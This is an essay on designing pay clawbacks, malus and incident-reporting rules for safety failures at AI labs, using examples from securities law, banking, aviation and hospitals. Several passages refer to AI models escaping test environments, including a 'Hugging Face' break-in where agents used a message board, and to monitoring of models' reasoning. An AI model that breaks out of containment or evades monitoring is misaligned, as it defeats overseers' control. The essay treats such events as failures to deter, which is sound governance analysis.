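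When a company has to restate its accounts because they materially broke financial reporting requirements, the rule requires it to recover excess incentive pay from current and former executive officers on what the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) calls a "no-fault" basis. The SEC's guide to the rule, *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, defines the excess as what the executive received beyond what she would have received under the corrected figures. Recovery covers the three completed financial years before the company had to restate.

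Suppose an executive received a $2 million bonus based on reported profits, but the corrected profits would have earned her only $1.4 million. She owes the company $600,000, even if an accountant she had never met made the error. The rule's text, reproduced by the accountancy firm PwC, forbids the company to indemnify executives against this loss. A lab would need a similar ban for any no-fault penalty.

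This is closer to a refund than a penalty, so the lack of a fault requirement is much easier to defend. When the SEC adopted the rule, Gensler stressed that it recovered pay executives had never been entitled to, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*. Shares that a lab gave an engineer for staying four years are different, because a later break-in does not mean the lab miscalculated her award.

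A lab could create a true equivalent by attaching part of a bonus to a safety result it can check. If it paid a manager $100,000 for completing every required evaluation and later found that one was missing, it could take back the money without asking whose fault that was. Few managers could reasonably claim they had earned it. In the worked case, the prospect of losing $100,000 would be enough to make care worthwhile if audits detected half of all lapses.

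### Rule 10D-1 at AI labs

Rule 10D-1 works through the stock exchanges. Every company listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange must have a policy that complies with the rule, and companies already listed had until 1 December 2023 to adopt one (Trotter, 2025, *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*). The rule began to apply to Anthropic when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. As of December, OpenAI was still private and therefore not covered.

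Listing on a stock exchange does not give Anthropic a penalty for safety failures. The pay-recovery rule for listed companies applies only when a company restates its accounts, and a skipped evaluation or a break-in would not normally make the accounts wrong. The rule also covers only executive officers, which leaves out five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Even after a restatement, it might recover little from an award that vests with time, because the size of that award was not based on the company's results.

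The rule's history also suggests that a no-fault trigger can still leave a lot to argue about. Much of the dispute has been over which corrections count. In a "Big R" restatement, a company reissues past accounts that contained a material error. In a "little r" restatement, each past error was too small to matter, but correcting them all at once would distort the current year.

Trotter repeats an SEC example in which a company overstates a cost by $20 a year for five years. The error is immaterial in each year, but correcting the first four years' $80 total in year five would be material, so the company has to revise the earlier accounts. According to Mondaq, SEC staff estimated that little r restatements might be about three times as common as Big R ones, so including them greatly widened the rule.

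Trotter, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argues that this makes the rule unlawful. The statute requires "material noncompliance", and he thinks a company that corrects small errors before they become material has never met that condition. The SEC replied that such an error would be material to the current year if left uncorrected. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule, partly because they thought it too broad. If a lab adopts a no-fault trigger for any "material" incident, its executives will probably dispute the word "material" in a similar way.

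The SEC has since moved to reduce what companies disclose about the rule. At a discussion of pay disclosure in June 2025, commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested that the scope of the clawback rules may have "increased uncertainty" (Grogan-Fenn, *Relaxing Rules*, 2025). On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed removing the clawback checkboxes from the cover of annual reports, along with some disclosures about how companies apply recovery. The duty to recover pay would stay the same (Akin, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure*, 2026).

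The proposal would also limit the detailed pay tables to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and end a separate disclosure about risks that pay policies create. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal, outsiders will find it harder to learn whether a listed lab has a safety penalty or has ever used one.

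### Whether clawbacks improve conduct

Companies are checking more often whether they have to recover pay. The National Law Review reports that the share flagging a recovery analysis rose from 18% in 2024 to 38% in 2025. An analysis may conclude that nobody owes anything, so these figures do not measure how much money companies recovered. They also do not show whether the accounts became more accurate.

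A fall in restatements would not prove that clawbacks prevent errors. Executives who stand to lose pay have a reason to prevent errors, but also a reason to decide that an error is too small to correct. They can also reach a profit target in ways that never lead to a restatement, such as cutting research or delaying repairs. Companies that adopted clawbacks before the rule required them are an imperfect guide, since their boards may already have been stricter than most.

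To find out whether clawbacks reduced misstatement or moved it elsewhere, researchers would need to track both the accounts and the spending decisions behind them. At a lab, they would similarly need to compare the number of reported incidents with how many risky tests the lab ran and how closely it monitored them. A drop in incidents would be reassuring only if testing and monitoring had not dropped too.

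### Combining the two

UK banks already use both approaches, since one of their triggers requires misbehaviour or error and the other two do not. A lab could apply a no-fault trigger to executives and a fault-based one to everyone else.

This division fits the economics fairly well. Executives decide how many models to release and how much to spend on containment, and a fault-based trigger controls such decisions badly. They also tend to hold enough unvested equity to make a large penalty possible. At Anthropic's listing price, the unvested shares either Amodei held at the end of 2025 would have covered a $10 million penalty many times over. If executives lose pay regardless of who was at fault, they also gain less by blaming a junior engineer.

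Executives can reasonably object that they may lose pay over a failure they inherited. Someone who takes over a testing division should not lose shares because a model escapes the next day through a flaw from the previous year. The scheme could exempt new executives for their first six months while still covering the predecessor who left the flaw behind. Executives may also demand higher pay for taking this risk, and if a lab agrees too readily, the penalty will be largely symbolic.

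A more serious objection to a no-fault trigger is that executives control whether anyone discovers the event. An honest investigation can cost them money and can never clear them. A lab that adopts this trigger would need people outside the executives' control to decide whether an incident took place. It might also limit the no-fault trigger to incidents after release and use a process trigger for hazardous tests, so that executives do not protect their pay by testing less.

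Staff also object that two people could contribute equally to a failure, yet the senior one would lose pay automatically while the junior one went through months of investigation. Some staff would prefer a small, certain loss to a long investigation. Job titles are a poor guide to who made the decision, so the no-fault group should include anyone with the power to approve a release or a hazardous test.

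The board could also presume fault after a serious event and let the person rebut it by showing that she took the required precautions. This puts the burden of proof on her, since she usually knows more about her own work than the board does. If 95% of careful people could clear themselves and 20% of careless people could do so by bluffing, the penalty in the worked case would have to exceed about $380,000, and a careful person's expected loss would be only about $380. But those results depend on good records. An engineer whose manager never wrote down an instruction could lose her shares for following it, and everyone would spend more time documenting their work to protect themselves.

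A lab could also apply a small no-fault cut to everyone responsible for the activity and a larger one to anyone it finds at fault. With a no-fault cut of $50,000, the additional penalty for fault would have to exceed about $382,000 in the worked case. A careful person would expect to lose about $1,765, twice as much as under the purely fault-based trigger, but would have some reason to be careful in ways that no investigator can see. Colleagues and future employers may treat even the small cut as a sign of guilt, so the lab would have to state clearly that it is not a finding against anyone. Like other collective penalties, a cut applied to a whole team would also fall on people who had no influence over the decision.

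## Dividing the penalty among individuals, managers and teams

An AI lab can seldom trace a bad release to one person. Suppose evaluators run out of time on a required test, and their manager reports the testing as "substantially complete". The security team relies on that report when it decides how closely to watch the model, and an executive approves the release after reading a one-page summary. Each can give a reason for what they did, yet the lab has released a model without completing a required test.

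When many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where people usually blame a failure on whoever is in charge or on the whole organisation. But the person in charge may have had little to do with the decision, and blaming the organisation lets everyone in it avoid personal responsibility. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a full excuse.

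On this view, one person's blame does not reduce another's. If the manager and the executive could each have prevented the release, both may be fully to blame, so a pay scheme need not make their shares add up to 100%.

### Why splitting a penalty weakens it

The economics of teams gives another reason not to divide a fixed sum. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) considers a group in which outsiders can observe the joint result but not each member's effort. A member takes the right amount of care only if she bears all of each extra dollar of loss, because otherwise she makes all the effort of being careful and receives only part of the benefit. But if two or more members together bear exactly the loss, they can't each bear all of every extra dollar, so at least one of them will take too little care.

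Holmstrom's solution was an outsider, such as an employer, who can take more from the team than the amount lost. In a simple version, everyone forfeits their pay if the joint result falls short of a target. The outsider has to keep the money. If a lab shared forfeited stock among the remaining staff, they would profit from a colleague's failure.

Suppose a release team has 20 members, and each can cut the chance of a serious failure by 0.4 percentage points by doing $4,000 of extra work. If they all do it, the chance falls from 10% to 2%. The work is worthwhile for a member only if 0.4% of what she would lose after a failure is at least $4,000, so she must stand to lose at least $1 million ($4,000 ÷ 0.004). The lab would therefore need to put $20 million at stake across the team to get $80,000 of extra work. If it instead split a single $1 million penalty equally, each member would risk $50,000,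 and doing the extra work would save her only $200 on average.

| Arrangement | How much one person's care lowers her chance of a penalty | Pay she must have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Group penalty, 20 people | 0.4 points, for $4,000 of work | $1 million |
| Group penalty, 40 people with half the influence each | 0.2 points, for $4,000 of work | $2 million |
| Individual penalty, with audits that detect half of lapses | 50 points, for $4,000 of work | $8,000 |
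| Penalty on an executive who controls the release | 4 points, for $20,000 of work | $500,000 |

Few engineers have $1 million in unvested shares to forfeit. Even a careful team would fail 2% of the time, so a $1 million penalty on each member would cost her $20,000 on average, five times the cost of taking care. Where a lab can check the steps each person took, it should penalise people for their own lapses. Group penalties make more sense for the few people with a large influence on the result.

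The example also assumes that each person's care reduces the risk by the same amount whatever the others do. But staff often check the same thing. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw, it gets past the first four about 6% of the time, so the fifth reviewer's care prevents a bad release in only about 3% of cases, compared with 50% if she worked alone. Adding reviewers makes the release safer but gives each one less reason to check carefully.

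### How rarely penalties reach senior managers

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024) reports a staff analysis which found that UK banks spared senior managers in 80% of the risk events that led to malus. "Senior managers" here means people in a Senior Management Function, one of a bank's most senior roles. The bank must set out each person's responsibilities in writing.

The PRA does not give the number of events or the amounts of money, so the finding could rest on a small sample. Senior managers may have been blameless in some cases, for example when a trader deceived a manager who had supervised him properly. But it would be surprising if they bore no responsibility for controls or supervision in four out of five events. The PRA had already told banks not to limit penalties to the people directly at fault, and the 80% figure suggests that many had not followed this advice.

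The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) therefore proposed a rule requiring banks to consider penalties further up the management chain. The final version, rule 11.4A, came into force on 16 October 2025. It requires a bank to set specific criteria for adjusting pay, which must cover situations where "by virtue of their role or seniority, it is reasonable" to hold a material risk taker responsible for the event or for weaknesses relevant to it. When the criteria are met, the bank must "consider" an adjustment.

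A bank could comply by considering a penalty and deciding against it, but the rule makes it harder for a remuneration committee to overlook senior managers. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), one respondent to the consultation suggested removing the word "seniority", but the regulator kept it. The rule covers only performance years that began on or after 16 October 2025. A bank whose performance year matches the calendar year would first apply it to 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the 80% has fallen.

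The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement suggests that a bank consider penalizing, among others, managers who did not take adequate steps to control their team's conduct, senior people in control functions that failed, and the senior staff who set the bank's culture and strategy. After a collective or pervasive failure, the bank can cut the bonus pool for a business unit or the whole firm, whether or not it also penalizes individuals.

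An AI lab could likewise start with a wide list of people and reduce or remove their penalties as it learns how close each was to the failure. A lab that starts with whoever made the last visible mistake may never examine the executive who set an impossible deadline.

### Three cuts imposed from the top

Governments and boards have sometimes cut pay by rank without working out how much each person contributed to the failure. In March 2023, UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse with state support. That May, the Swiss finance ministry ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all outstanding variable pay for its executive board, halve it for managers one level below the board and cut it by a quarter for managers two levels below the board.

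About 1,000 people lost a total of CHF 62 million, according to the Swiss finance ministry's factsheet, *Massnahmen des Bundesrates zu variablen Vergütungen Credit Suisse / UBS*. The ministry limited the cuts to three levels because it considered those people responsible and because wider cuts might have driven away staff the bank needed. The executive board had already waived its variable pay, Swissinfo reports, so the harshest part of the order may have taken little from its members. The board of directors lost nothing because its members received fixed fees. An AI lab would have the same gap if its directors received no pay that the scheme could cut.

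The fall in the share price had already cost staff far more. Their deferred awards were worth CHF 2.76 billion when the bank granted them and CHF 635 million at the time of the order. Deferring pay in shares can therefore impose a large collective penalty without any trigger, but only if the failure damages the company's value.

Twelve managers challenged the order. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023* (2025) says the court ruled for them because the banking law allowed only temporary restrictions while state aid lasted. It also notes that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks through wrongdoing. LawInside's legal commentary, *La constitutionnalité de la suppression des bonus des cadres de Credit Suisse*, adds that the ministry had never examined whether the managers contributed to the bank's risk-taking.

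The Swiss Supreme Court overturned that judgment on 16 September 2026, and its decision is final. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court* reports that the judges held that merely postponing the bonuses would still let staff benefit from state aid later. They read the law's time limit as a limit on when the government could order a cut, not on how long the cut could last.

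The judges also rejected the managers' claim that the order was a punishment, according to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*. They considered its purpose preventive and its scaling of cuts by rank proportionate, and noted that the managers' pay plans had warned of possible cancellation. The ruling gives an AI lab only limited support for cuts by rank, because the Swiss order rested on a law about state aid, whereas a lab would have to rely on its contracts. A lab that described the cut as a penalty for misconduct would also have more trouble defending it without evidence about each person.

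Qantas, the Australian airline, made a much smaller cut after a hacker obtained the personal data of about six million customers. The airline detected the attack on 30 June 2025, the last day of its financial year. Bloomberg's *Qantas CEO, Top Executives Lose $522,000 in Pay for Cyberattack* (2025) reports that chief executive Vanessa Hudson lost A$250,000 and five other executives lost a combined A$550,000. According to RTÉ, the board attributed the cuts to shared accountability and made them before the investigations had finished.

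Some reports made the penalty sound larger than it was. RTÉ describes a 15% cut in bonuses, but Information Age's *Qantas trims executive bonuses over data breach* describes a cut of 15 percentage points. Reuters' *Australia’s Qantas Airways penalises CEO over data breach with bonus cut* reports that Hudson still received a short-term bonus of A$2.04 million, about 11% less than she would have received without the cut. Her total pay rose from A$4.38 million to A$6.31 million.

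Microsoft's cut was larger, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had requested it. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's systems and read the email of senior US officials. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded the next year that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Nadella then asked the company's board to reduce his cash bonus to reflect his personal accountability for security. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, according to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards.

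| Case | Who lost pay | How the cut was divided | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | About 1,000 managers | 100%, 50% or 25% of outstanding variable pay, by rank | CHF 68,000 on average, against about CHF 1.4 million of untouched cash pay in their last year |
| Qantas, 2025 | Chief executive and five others | 15 percentage points off each bonus | A$250,000 for the chief executive, against total pay of A$6.31 million |
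| Microsoft, 2024 | Chief executive | About half his cash bonus | About $5.5 million, against total pay of $79.1 million |

Cutting pay by rank is quick and reaches people whom an investigation might clear for lack of evidence. But an executive whose total pay rises by 44% or 63% in the year of a failure has not lost much, even if the penalty makes headlines. A lab should therefore publish total pay alongside the penalty. It also can't rely on its chief executive to volunteer for a cut, as Nadella did.

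### Fairness, peer pressure and departures

Under a team penalty, a security engineer who built a sound sandbox could lose her shares because an evaluator in another building falsified a result. But if only the evaluator loses pay, the executive who cut testing time from four weeks to one escapes a penalty for a decision that may have mattered more. Fairness is therefore a stronger reason to include managers in the penalty than to include everyone.

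The best argument for penalising a team is that colleagues often know who is cutting corners long before the board does. In the 20-person example, if everyone has $1 million at stake, one member's lapse costs each colleague $4,000 on average, so it is worth spending $500 of time to check her work. With only $50,000 at stake, the lapse costs each colleague $200, and the check is no longer worthwhile. Each member may also leave the checking to someone else. Peer pressure is likely to work better among four evaluators who share the same test logs than in a release team of 20 who rarely see each other's work.

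A shared penalty can also encourage the team to keep quiet. Suppose a model escapes its test environment without causing visible harm, and the board has a 30% chance of finding out if nobody reports it. If discovery would cost each of the 20 members $1 million, each person's expected loss is $300,000 if everyone stays silent. A member who reports the escape would raise that loss by $700,000 for herself and each colleague. Even if the lab exempted her from the penalty, her report would still cost each colleague that much.

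Some staff will leave if they can lose pay for other people's mistakes, and the most careful may find new jobs most easily. UK banks complained that long deferral periods made it hard to recruit from technology companies and elsewhere. The Prudential Regulation Authority also cites evidence that banks may have compensated staff for longer deferral by raising their total pay and paying more of it as fixed salary. If AI researchers won similar compensation for the risk of team penalties, labs would pay them more but have less to withhold.

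When a UK bank compensates a new recruit for pay she forfeited by leaving her last job, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects that payment to remain subject to malus and clawback. AI labs face no equivalent rule, so a rival could replace a researcher's lost shares without conditions. A lab can reduce these problems by keeping team penalties small and limiting them to people who worked on the release.

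### Assigning shares by authority, knowledge and power to stop

A board could rate everyone on the initial list in three ways, using the record from the time of the release:

- **Authority:** 2 if she approved the release or set the conditions for it, 1 if she controlled the part of the work that failed, and 0 otherwise.
- **Knowledge:** 2 if she knew of the problem or deliberately avoided finding out, 1 if she should have known, and 0 if she could not reasonably have known.
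- **Power to stop:** 1 if she could halt the release herself, ½ if she could delay it or alert someone who could halt it, and 0 if she could do neither or tried and was overruled.

Her share would then be *power to stop × (authority + knowledge) ÷ 4*. This is a share of the largest penalty the scheme allows for her, so other people's shares do not affect it. The table applies the formula to an invented release with a missing evaluation.

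| Person | Authority | Knowledge | Power to stop | Share of maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who saw the gap and approved the release | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Head of evaluations who knew and could have blocked it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Chief executive who set the conditions but received a false summary | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Researcher who heard about the gap and told nobody | 0 | 2 | ½ | 25% |
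| Evaluator who reported the gap and was overruled | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to 250%. If they had to total 100%, each person could reduce her own penalty by getting more colleagues blamed. Under the formula, an executive with full authority also cannot avoid a penalty just because nobody told her about the problem. This makes the scheme partly no-fault, so a lab that wants a purely fault-based one should set the share to zero whenever knowledge is zero.

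The weights are a matter of judgment, and the ratings could look more precise than they are. Two reviewers should therefore score each person separately and explain any difference. The formula is meant for honest failures to act, so anyone who wrote the false summary should face the maximum penalty regardless of their other scores.

Executives might try to lower their scores by delegating approval to someone junior. Under UK banking rules, a senior manager who delegates must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee how that person uses the responsibility, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). A lab could keep an executive's authority score unchanged after she delegates. It should also record who holds each task before a release, much as the PRA expects banks to break senior managers' responsibilities into documented tasks. The board would still need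 to check whether people could use their powers in practice. If a manager had threatened to dismiss the last person who halted a release, the next person had little practical ability to halt one.

The formula would give different shares to several people involved in the Hugging Face incident. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July presumably had full authority and could have refused, so that person's share would be 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on what they knew or should have known about the agents' message board. For a member of the team that saw the message board in May, the share would be 25% if she told nobody, and zero if she reported it to someone who could have halted the tests but did not. OpenAI has not published who approved the restart or whom the May team told, and a board would need both facts to assign these shares.

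## Penalising lapses without silencing reports

An engineer who forgets to run a safety test may be the only person who knows. If she could lose shares by admitting it, she has good reason to keep quiet, and the lab loses the chance to run the test before the model does harm. Airlines and hospitals have dealt with the same problem for decades, and many have tried to build a just culture, in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but the organisation still punishes reckless or concealed acts.

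### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that staff will not report errors to an employer who punishes every error, but that a blanket amnesty would look unjust to colleagues who see dangerous conduct go unpunished. Staff therefore need to know in advance which conduct will be punished. One test he recommended is to imagine someone with similar training and experience in the same position. If that person would probably have made the same mistake, blaming the individual achieves little.

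Many hospitals use a version developed by the safety consultant David Marx, which divides conduct into three kinds. The examples here apply it to the engineer.

| Conduct | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She means to run the test and forgets | Support her and fix the process |
| At-risk behaviour | She skips it because her team regards it as a formality | Coach her and change the habit |
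| Recklessness | She skips it although earlier results had alarmed her | Discipline her |

At-risk behaviour is probably the most common of these at a lab working to tight deadlines, and the hardest to judge. If every evaluator skips the same test, Reason's comparison would excuse them all. It would then make more sense to penalise the manager who let the habit spread.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that such categories are less objective than they look. The same act can seem like an error to one judge and recklessness to another, so he thought who draws the line matters more than where it falls. His objection is serious for a lab, because hindsight can make a forgotten test look reckless after a break-in. A lab that wants pay penalties still has to draw a line, but it can publish examples of acts on each side of it before anything goes wrong.

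### How aviation protects reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if someone else received the reports, so it gave that job to NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms.

Suppose a pilot flies into restricted airspace by mistake and sends NASA a report. NASA stamps the date on a strip with her name on it, returns the strip and keeps no copy. It then removes any other identifying details from the report. The FAA will not ask for the report or use it in an enforcement case. But NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

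If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

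In NASA's summary, the ten days run only from the event, which is harsher on a pilot who discovers her mistake late. Either way, the report works like insurance, because she benefits from sending it even if she suspects that the FAA already knows.

The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, restricts employers as well as regulators. Under the UK text of *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, an aviation employer must not subject staff to "any prejudice" because of information in a safety report, which presumably rules out a pay cut. The protection also covers people mentioned in the report. Employers must consult staff representatives before writing their own just-culture rules.

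The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or people who seriously disregard an obvious risk and show a "profound failure of professional responsibility", if this disregard and failure cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. Ordinary carelessness would therefore remain protected. The regulator's own promise not to prosecute is narrower than the FAA's because it covers only inadvertent violations that come to light solely through a report.

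The table shows what would happen to the engineer if her lab copied either set of rules.

| Lapse | US programme | UK version of the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| She forgets the test and reports it three days later | No penalty | No penalty |
| She skips it to meet a deadline and reports it three days later | Penalty possible, because she acted deliberately | Depends on whether this is wilful misconduct |
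| She forgets it, notices and says nothing, and a colleague reports it two months later | Penalty possible, because she missed the ten-day limit | Possibly no penalty, because the rule protects people whom a report mentions |

The last result is awkward, so a lab that borrowed the European wording should state that anyone who hides a lapse loses the protection, no matter who eventually reports it.

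### Why a better team may record more errors

Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. In 1996 she reported that investigators had detected more errors in those units. Psych Safety's summary of her paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, describes how she reached this finding.

Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that harmed or could have harmed patients, and the units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. She also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey,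 ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the units ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. The independent ranking also matched the error rates closely, except for one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish errors. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit, who had hurt a patient, said the manager made her feel "on trial".

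Edmondson attributed this to a greater willingness to report among staff in the better-led units. Two other results support her explanation. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which nobody had a reason to hide, were unrelated to the survey scores. The correlation with coaching was also 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the chart review.

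The sample was only eight units, though, and the correlation of 0.55 with the survey's direct measure of willingness to report was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected, so her results do not show that open units made fewer mistakes.

They do give a lab good reason not to base pay penalties on the number of incidents. Suppose one team makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The lab would count 16 errors for the first team and 8 for the second, and penalise the safer team. Comparing teams within the same lab would not avoid this because, as Edmondson told Harvard Magazine, the effect occurs at the level of small groups and depends on their managers.

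An incident count would also have penalised Anthropic for searching its old test records, which is how it found its models' break-ins. A lab that wants a numerical measure should have outsiders audit a random sample of each team's work and calculate what share of the errors they find had already been reported by the team. A low share would be a better reason for concern than a large number of reported incidents.

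### OpenAI's threat to vested equity

AI labs have no equivalent of NASA to receive reports, so staff have to trust their employer. OpenAI gave its staff reason to doubt it in 2024, when Vox revealed that people leaving the company had to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or risk losing all their vested equity. According to The Hindu, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the provision existed but said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have.

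Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms and set up an anonymous hotline for staff concerns. But such a threat can silence staff even if no one carries it out. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company. People with smaller savings or weaker convictions might have signed.

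A clawback clause for safety failures would give a lab a similar power over vested shares. Staff could reasonably fear that the lab would use the clause against critics, whatever its purpose. The award should therefore state that no one can lose pay for criticising the company or for taking a safety concern to the board, a regulator or an authorised outside assessor.

### The departures of October 2026

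On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on keeping models' written reasoning visible to the people who monitor them. The dismissals followed a leak investigation that began after the news site The Information described the design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. They had been talking to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

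OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach of trust beyond what their public letter covered and promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". But it gave no further details of what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

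Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his visible-reasoning proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it.

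Wang's account is the closest to a self-reported lapse. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three whistleblower advocates, says she did so within minutes. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening the inbox. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so the public reason for her dismissal is unclear.

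The published evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI retaliated against the three researchers. The company may be keeping some evidence private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. But even if OpenAI is right about every disputed fact, colleagues who do not know which rule the three broke cannot tell how to avoid breaking it. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside assessors or raise concerns. His account is second-hand, but one would expect such fear when the reasons are secret.

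David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public in the same weeks, had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen its safety reports on 12 major launches. In an Atlantic essay, he raised a different concern, arguing that the company released systems and fixed problems as they appeared, without enough care beforehand. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

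Robinson wanted labs to work more like airports and nuclear plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's inevitable error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had worked on safety in those fields. In a post that thezvi quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". If they are right, a lab that copied aviation's reporting rules would adopt only part of what makes flying safe. It would also have a poor case for taking an engineer's shares over a slip that a second check should have caught.

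Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson considered staying at OpenAI to fight for change but thought the company moved too fast for that to work. Protecting people who report problems will achieve little if nobody has time to act on their reports.

### Protecting people who report their own lapses

A lab could adapt the aviation rules like this:

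> A person who reports her own lapse in writing within ten days of discovering it loses no pay if the lapse was an honest error. If she knowingly skipped a required step, the report reduces her penalty by 60%. Neither protection applies if she was reckless or left an important fact out of the report.

Fully exempting staff who report their own deliberate lapses would be too generous. The careless employee in the earlier worked case saved $30,000 by avoiding extra work. With a full exemption, she could skip the test, report the lapse after the release and keep the $30,000. With the reduced penalty, she would lose $40,000 instead of the full $100,000, leaving her $10,000 worse off than if she had taken care.

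She also has to prefer reporting to silence. If audits detect half of all lapses, staying silent costs her $50,000 on average, so reporting is better even though she is certain to lose $40,000. But if audits detect only a tenth, silence costs her $10,000 on average and she has no financial reason to report. To give her one, the lab would need to cut a reporter's penalty by more than 90%, audit more often or punish concealment much more heavily.

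The lab could also waive the whole penalty for an employee who deliberately skipped a test if she reports it while the lab can still run the test before release. At that point, her shortcut has saved little and her report is most valuable.

Pay protection alone would not have helped Wang, because an employee who is dismissed usually loses all her unvested shares. A lab could ignore its malus rules and take the same shares by dismissing her. The scheme should therefore let a person's shares continue to vest if the lab dismisses her for a lapse she reported in time and the report qualifies for full protection. It should also require the lab to give written reasons for any dismissal within, say, a year of a safety report. This would make it harder to dismiss a poor performer who reports a lapse only to keep her job, but the lab could still do so if it had documented her poor work.

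### Separating the learning investigation from the pay inquiry

After an incident, a lab needs staff to explain quickly what they did and why. They will be more careful about what they admit if the same interview could cost them their shares. NASA's role suggests a solution in which one team investigates the causes and keeps its interviews confidential, while the people deciding on pay gather their own evidence.

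The pay inquiry could use test logs, release approvals and messages that existed before the interviews began. It could also question people itself, after telling them that their answers may affect their pay. For the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July, the approval and the alerts that preceded it would probably show who made the decision and much of what that person knew. They might not show why the restart seemed reasonable, so the person would have to choose whether to explain that to the pay inquiry.

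It is hard to keep the safety investigation separate from the pay inquiry. An investigator who hears in an interview that someone ignored a warning could tell the pay inquiry which message to look for without passing on the interview. The FAA's promise covers information "derived" from a report as well as the report. If a lab made the same promise, an early interview might put almost all the lab's evidence off limits, because everyone would have learned where to look from the person who confessed.

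As a practical compromise, the lab could copy and seal all the ordinary records on the first day. The pay inquiry could use anything in that copy, but nobody from the learning investigation may tell the pay team where to look. This would cost more and take longer than a single investigation, and the two teams might reach different conclusions. For a minor incident with no prospect of a penalty, the lab should skip the pay inquiry.

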